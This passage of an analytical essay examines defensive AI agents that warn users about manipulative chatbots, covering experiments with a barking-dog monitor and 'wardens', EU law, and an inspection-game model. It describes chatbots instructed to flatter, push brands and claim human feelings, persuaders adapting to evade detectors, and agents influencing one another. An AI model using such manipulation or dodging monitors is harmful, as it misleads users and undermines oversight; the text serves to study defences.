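A defensive agent can help people notice manipulation, resist it, or both. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) measured these outcomes separately. Their program shows an animated dog beside a chat window. An open model checks each of the chatbot's replies for flattery, bias towards a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, topics slipped in without the user asking, and encouragement of harmful behaviour. When it finds one, the dog barks and the user sees a short prompt to reconsider.

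The researchers had 150 Americans, in five groups of 30, plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation on social media with a chatbot's help. They instructed the chatbot to use one of these tactics in 10 of its 28 replies. In one of those replies, it praised a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than the alternative. Participants could click a flag on any message that looked manipulative.

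| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged its manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Barking dog, with a prompt the user could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Barking dog, with a prompt the user had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible prompt reduced compliance by more than chance could easily explain. Half the people without protection (15) picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% (four) of those who saw this prompt. Making people write an answer didn't help, although the researchers had expected that to work best. But the differences among the four protected groups could all be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a warning at the time works better than a briefing.

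Some of the fall in compliance may reflect general reluctance rather than better judgement, since a person who rejected every suggestion after a bark would score well even if some of the suggestions were good. The dog also barked too often. In the group with the dismissable prompt, about a third of the barks came at replies in which the researchers had planned no manipulation, and human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such replies.

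Four in five participants flagged no manipulative messages, and no protection made a reliable difference to flagging. People who saw the dismissable prompt resisted manipulation better but didn't report more of it afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognizing manipulation and resisting it may be separate. Another explanation for the low numbers is that people saw no point in flagging a message the dog had already barked at, but this wouldn't explain why they reported no more manipulation at the end.

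Noticing a tactic didn't reliably lead people to resist it either. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings or memories more often than any other tactic, in 14% of cases, but still went along with the chatbot 73% of the time. They flagged flattery in only 4% of cases and went along with it 77% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who realised that an assistant was steering their shopping often still chose the product it promoted.

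On a seven-point scale, DISARM lowered people's belief that the chatbot had good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 and raised their rating of its advice as biased from 4.3 to 5.6. Their intention to act on the advice fell less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics, and they were as confident in their final beliefs as people without DISARM.

People's replies to the chatbot may explain how they resisted. In 40% of their messages, DISARM's users continued the conversation. In 28%, they disputed what the chatbot had said, for example by asking for evidence or explaining why the advice didn't fit their situation. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often tended to move further towards the harmful belief, and those who disputed its claims tended to move less. Accusing it of manipulation was not reliably related to the direction of change. These correlations are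 weak, and people chose their own responses, so disputing the claims may not be what protected them. But the results fit the finding that people argued back more after learning a chatbot's intent, and they suggest that a defensive agent should give voters questions to ask as well as reasons to be suspicious.

### Agents that deal with persuaders for the user

With all these protections, users still talk to the persuaders themselves. A defensive agent could do more by dealing with the persuaders for them. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose something along these lines in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect AI agents to handle much of what people do online. They argue that "platform agents", which the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce control, will increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They propose "agent advocates" instead,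 which users control and which protect users' autonomy and choices.

They argue that such advocates need public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, common standards so that agents can work with different services, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting them out. These proposals are about who should control agents in general, and they haven't been tested as a defence against persuasion.

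An advocate for the bus voter could receive the Yes agent's message and ask for the study behind it and any others the campaign knows about. It would pass the claims to the No agent for a reply, limiting each side to 150 words. It would then check the sources and send her one page with both cases, the points in dispute and any questions neither side would answer. She could still ask to see the original messages.

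This would give her most of the advantages that debate judges have and voters usually lack. If both campaigns knew that the advocate would always mark unsupported claims, they might also be less likely to invent evidence.

Persuaders could then target the advocate. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, AI agents deciding on their own gave the manipulator what it wanted about a third of the time. Adding a warden reduced the rate to 12.3%, so an advocate might need a second program to watch its conversations. Other experiments found that AI judges can favour whichever side speaks first, or become less accurate after reading a debate. An advocate's mistakes would also be harder to notice than a warden's, because a voter can see a warden's bad note and ignore it, but wouldn't know about an argument the advocate left out.

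### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. This kind of disclosure had no effect on persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They point out that their result concerns direct conversations with a chatbot, and that labels may still be useful in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post. The covert AI accounts on Reddit show how hard this can be to tell.

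Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. An invented study about commuting times is deceptive, but a regulator would struggle to show that it caused a voter significant harm. A selection of true facts would be even harder to bring under the ban.

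The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, but the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot took effect as planned.

None of these rules makes a campaign reveal its agent's instructions. The closest model is the EU's Regulation 2024/900, which requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. Advertisers that use personal data to choose their audience must also explain the main criteria they used. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but they see its approach as a better template than labels that read only "AI".

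Most US states have no disclosure rule for AI campaign texts. But a California law passed in 2018 forbids using a bot online to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot.

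## Where defensive agents reach their limits

In the tests of defensive agents, researchers set how often the persuader manipulated people. Outside a test, a campaign can decide whether manipulation is worth the risk, and a voter can decide whether protection is worth the trouble. Each decision depends on the other, because protection is wasted if every campaign is honest and manipulation is safe if no voter is protected. Game theorists call this an inspection game and have used it to study policing and arms control.

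### An inspection game between users and persuaders

Suppose each user meets a randomly chosen persuader, and neither knows what the other has decided. Running a defensive agent costs the user *c* = 1, which covers money, attention and delay. The agent detects manipulation with probability *d* = 0.5, and detection spares the user a harm of *h* = 10. Manipulation that goes undetected earns the persuader *g* = 4 more than honesty would. If the agent detects it, the persuader gains nothing and pays a penalty of *p* = 12. (The numbers are invented.) The average results are:

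| | Persuader is honest | Persuader manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| User has no protection | User 0, persuader 0 | User −10, persuader +4 |
| User runs a defensive agent | User −1, persuader 0 | User −6, persuader −4 |

If a share *x* of persuaders manipulate, protection saves a user *xdh* on average and costs her *c*. She is indifferent to protection when *x* = *c*/(*dh*) = 20%. If a share *y* of users are protected, manipulation earns a persuader *g* − *yd*(*g* + *p*) on average, which is zero when *y* = *g*/(*d*(*g* + *p*)) = 50%.

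These two shares form the only equilibrium. If more than 20% of persuaders manipulated, every user would want protection, and manipulation would no longer benefit persuaders. If fewer did, users would switch their agents off, and manipulation would become worthwhile again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) studies a more general version of this model and also finds a single equilibrium, in which both inspection and violations continue.

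Without defensive agents, every persuader in the game would manipulate and every user would lose 10. At equilibrium, a fifth of persuaders manipulate, and users lose 2 on average whether or not they have protection. If manipulation disappeared, users would have no reason to pay for protection, and without it persuaders would manipulate again.

Heavier penalties don't change the share of persuaders who manipulate. If the penalty rises from 12 to 28, the share of protected users falls from 50% to 25%, but 20% of persuaders still manipulate. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the same paradox in law enforcement. In their version, inspections always detect a crime and the criminal keeps the proceeds, but the equilibrium crime rate again depends only on the inspectors' payoffs. Better detection, however, does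 reduce manipulation. If the agent detected 80% of it instead of 50%, the share of persuaders who manipulate would fall to 12.5%.

### Why manipulation and protection rise and fall in turn

Users and persuaders might never reach this equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of how strategies spread, a strategy becomes more common at a rate proportional to its advantage over the average. In this game, that gives

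rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(4 − 8*y*)

rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*)(5*x* − 1).

Suppose 20% of persuaders manipulate and 30% of users are protected. Manipulation is then the better strategy, so more persuaders adopt it, and users respond by getting protection. Once more than half of users are protected, manipulation starts to decline. Protection keeps growing until fewer than 20% of persuaders manipulate, and then users begin to drop their protection. When fewer than half are protected, manipulation starts to grow again. With these numbers, manipulation swings between about 5% and 45%, and protection between 30% and 70%.

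The swings never die down, because the quantity *x*(1 − *x*)⁴*y*⁴(1 − *y*)⁴ stays constant. It is largest at the equilibrium, so a population that starts elsewhere can't get there. Over a full cycle, manipulation averages 20% and protection 50%. But someone who measured manipulation at its lowest point might conclude that defensive agents had solved the problem, when manipulation was about to rise again.

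Whether the cycles last depends on how people learn. If a small, steady share of users and persuaders also switch strategies at random, the swings shrink and both sides settle near the equilibrium. In a small population, however, chance can widen the swings until one strategy dies out. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated this effect with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful peers. Crime almost always disappeared when penalties were either very high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and penalties in between worked worst. But people in this simulation could only copy strategies still in use, so crime could never return once it had disappeared, whereas a campaign can start manipulating voters again at any time.

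### When most alarms are false

So far the game has had no false alarms. Suppose the agent raises an alarm in 10% of honest conversations, and each one lowers the user's payoff by 5 because she rejects good advice. She then breaks even when 5*x* = 1 + 0.5(1 − *x*), so the equilibrium level of manipulation rises from 20% to 27%. That is close to the break-even point of about a fifth in the experiment with the warden.

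False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as manipulation gets rarer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. For every 1,000 messages, it gives these results:

| Share of messages that are manipulative | Manipulative messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
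| 5% | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

The detector is equally good in every row. But a user who sees that most of its alarms are false may start to ignore them, which gives persuaders a reason to manipulate again.

Existing wardens are much less accurate than this. In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, wardens sent a little over twice as many high-risk notes about manipulative advisers as about honest ones. At that ratio, about one high-risk note in ten would be about a manipulative adviser if 5% of advisers were manipulative, and about one in three if 20% were.

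A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the agent would miss more manipulation. A stricter threshold also can't make up for missing information. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports that AI judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on questions with objective answers, but couldn't do it without the source material behind those answers. The paper suggests letting the judge question the persuader, or examining the persuader's internal activity. A voter's agent could question a campaign's persuader, but the campaign is unlikely to allow access to its internal activity.

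The number of warnings a defensive agent gives is also a poor measure of harm. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study of 10,101 people that found that a model's tendency to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it manipulates. A defensive agent that counts suspicious messages could therefore warn most often about a persuader that hardly influences anyone.

### Persuaders that adapt

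The detection rate is fixed in the game, but real persuaders have a reason to lower it. The tests of defensive agents give little evidence of how far persuaders could do so, because neither Wachowiak and colleagues nor Poonsiriwong and colleagues report a persuader that adapted to the defence. The protection they measured might therefore not last.

The closest evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues' experiment on commercial persuasion. Models instructed to hide their persuasive intent succeeded with 40.7% of people, 20.5 percentage points fewer than models without that instruction. This suggests that a defence could weaken persuaders by making them hide their intent, even when it fails to detect them. But these models were hiding from people, not from a defensive agent, and the influence worked on people much more often than they noticed it.

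Manipulation can rise suddenly when the detection rate falls. If the rate drops from 50% to 30%, a third of persuaders manipulate and 83% of users need protection at the equilibrium. Below 25%, the expected penalty for manipulation is smaller than the gain, even if every user is protected. At 20%, for example, every persuader manipulates, and each user loses 9 but is still better off with protection than without it. This outcome is stable, but it leaves users almost as badly off as they would be if no defence existed.

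Smith, Guo and colleagues found in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) that AI agents can also influence one another, so a defensive agent is itself a possible target. The effects may outlast the conversation. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents behaved measurably differently on later research and coding tasks after being persuaded on an unrelated topic. Restarting a defensive agent before each conversation would stop such effects from carrying over, but it would also erase the agent's memory of any pressure that had built up over several weeks.

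### Can protected users protect everyone else?

At the equilibrium of the inspection game, users without protection benefit as much as those who pay for it. The average loss for unprotected users falls from 10 to 2, because persuaders who might meet a protected user are more cautious. This spillover is a prediction of the game that the experiments with defensive agents did not test, since they measured only what happened to their own participants.

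The prediction assumes that persuaders can't tell who is protected. If they could, they would be honest with protected users and manipulate everyone else, and unprotected users would lose 10 again. A warden's private notes help keep the protection hidden, but an advocate that answers the campaigns on a voter's behalf reveals itself with its first message.

Detection also has to carry a penalty for the persuader. If a private note only leads the user to ignore a manipulative message, the penalty is zero. The persuader still gains 4 half the time with protected users, so manipulation remains worthwhile no matter how many people have protection. Even if everyone had it, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to deter manipulation. Part of the penalty could come from voters who turn against a campaign when they learn that it manipulated them, as in the bus campaign example. Defensive agents could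 add to it by reporting what they detect to a regulator or a public register.

But false reports would penalize honest campaigns too. If agents wrongly reported 10% of honest conversations and the penalty were the same, 59% of users would need protection to make manipulation unprofitable, up from 50%. If they wrongly reported a third, honest campaigns would have no advantage over manipulative ones even if every user were protected.

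Finally, enough people have to keep their agents running when manipulation is rare, although each of them could save 1 by switching their agent off. Commitment can solve this problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to its equilibrium strategy, the other party obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Phone makers could provide a similar commitment by supplying defensive agents that are on by default. If 51% of users left them on permanently, manipulators would no longer gain from trying. The average loss would then be about 0.5 per user, compared with 2 when everyone decides separately.

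### Unequal access

If too few people can get a defensive agent, the spillover disappears. If only 40% of users can find one that works in their language and on their phone, and all of them run it, manipulation still earns persuaders 4 − 8 × 0.4 = 0.8 on average, so every persuader manipulates. Users without protection lose 10. Protected users lose 6, three times what they would lose if half of all users were protected, so in this example they would also gain if others got protection.

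One remedy is to make protection free. Small models provided most of the benefit of large ones in the warden simulations, so an inexpensive model on an ordinary phone might be enough. Public access to computing power and capable models, which Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose, would also help.

But free access doesn't ensure that people use the agent or read its notes. In an early trial for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 12 volunteers could consult a panel that listed every manipulative tactic the chatbot had used. They rarely opened it and said the amount of information was overwhelming, so the researchers removed the panel. Wealthy campaigns could also switch to better persuaders sooner than a public service could update its defensive agents.

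### Who owns and trains the defensive agent

An agent that comes with every phone would give its supplier a lot of influence. A company that sells advertisements in its chatbot has little reason to supply an agent that warns people about them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore kept their defensive agent, the "barking dog", separate from the chatbot it watched. They compared nine open models and chose one that other organisations could run independently. They hope the agent will eventually run on the user's own device, so that people don't have to send private conversations to another company.

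A defensive agent can be biased even if it is separate from the chatbot, because whoever trains it influences what it treats as manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might be more suspicious of some value systems or groups of people than of others. In the example of the bus campaigns, lying stopped helping a campaign when voters' agents caught more than two thirds of false claims. Suppose the agents catch 80% of the Yes campaign's false claims but only 50% of the No campaign's. The Yes campaign then does better by being honest, but the No campaign can still cut the expected Yes vote from 60% to 57.5% by denying a favourable study. This imbalance could arise even if nobody meant to favour either side.

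*Artificial Influence* warns that people's beliefs could come to depend on the small group who run persuasive AI systems. The same could be true of defensive systems. The paper discusses promoting honest AI by certifying how developers build a system or by checking its statements afterwards. Auditors could test a defensive agent by writing matched arguments for opposite causes and comparing how often it objects to each. That would reveal unequal treatment, but it wouldn't settle which emotional appeals should count as manipulation. The supplier could also change the agent after the audit.

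### When most people use the same model

If most people use the same defensive model, they share its weaknesses. Suppose a model misses half of all manipulative messages. If every protected user relies on it, any message it misses can reach all of them. If users are instead divided equally among five such models with unrelated weaknesses, a manipulative message can still reach half of them on average, but the chance that it gets past all five models is about 3%.

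Variety therefore helps most if the models share their alarms. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will catch the message and can alert the others' users. But false alarms spread too. If each model wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, the group will flag 23% of them. Requiring at least two models to agree works much better, catching 81% of manipulative messages and flagging only about 2% of honest ones.

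All these figures hold only if the models make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if their developers use similar data and tests. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for detecting manipulation and persuasion have no connection to how real people behave. If developers all train their models to do well on such benchmarks, the models may learn to look for the same suspicious phrases and overlook the same effective influence. Using models from more developers would not solve that problem. Developers would need tests based on what changes people's decisions, and these are slower and more expensive to run.

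### Dependence on the agent

People who rely on a defensive agent may stop checking claims themselves. Suppose a voter notices 20% of manipulative messages on her own and her agent catches 50%. If she stays alert, together they catch 60%. If she leaves everything to the agent, only 50% are caught, and if persuaders then adapt so that it catches only 10%, she is worse off than she was without it.

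She may also take the lack of a warning as approval and trust a message too much. Suppose 20% of messages are manipulative, and the agent catches half of those and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. An unflagged message then still has about a 12% chance of being manipulative, down from 20%.

One remedy would be to make people think instead of telling them what to do, but it isn't clear how. Requiring a written answer after each alert worked no better than a prompt that people could dismiss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they were repeated, though varying the warnings' appearance slowed this decline. The experiments with defensive agents were too short to show whether people's own judgement gets better or worse over months of use.

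### Filters that shut out sound arguments

A manipulative message can contain a sound argument. Suppose the No agent has a document showing that the bus network's costs are wrong, and sends it to the voter with a false claim that she has only an hour to read it. A filter that blocks manipulative messages would also block the document. The theory of competing persuaders assumes that each side can reveal what the other hides, so blocking messages can weaken the main protection that competition offers. Automated filters may be especially likely to block rebuttals, which often accuse someone of misleading the public and could be misclassified as attacks.

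A warden can only advise, so the voter would still see the document, along with a note about the false deadline. The note would alert her to the manipulation, but she would still have to work out which parts of the message to believe, and she may reject all of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* warns that poorly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of information from AI in general. It also cites evidence that disclosing a bias can backfire, because people may give the biased advice too much weight or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

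An advocate could instead pass on the document and leave out the deadline. This would work well when the evidence and the pressure are easy to separate, but often they aren't. If the No agent tells a voter on a tight budget to worry about the sales tax, an advocate that cuts that message as an emotional appeal also cuts one of her reasons to vote No.
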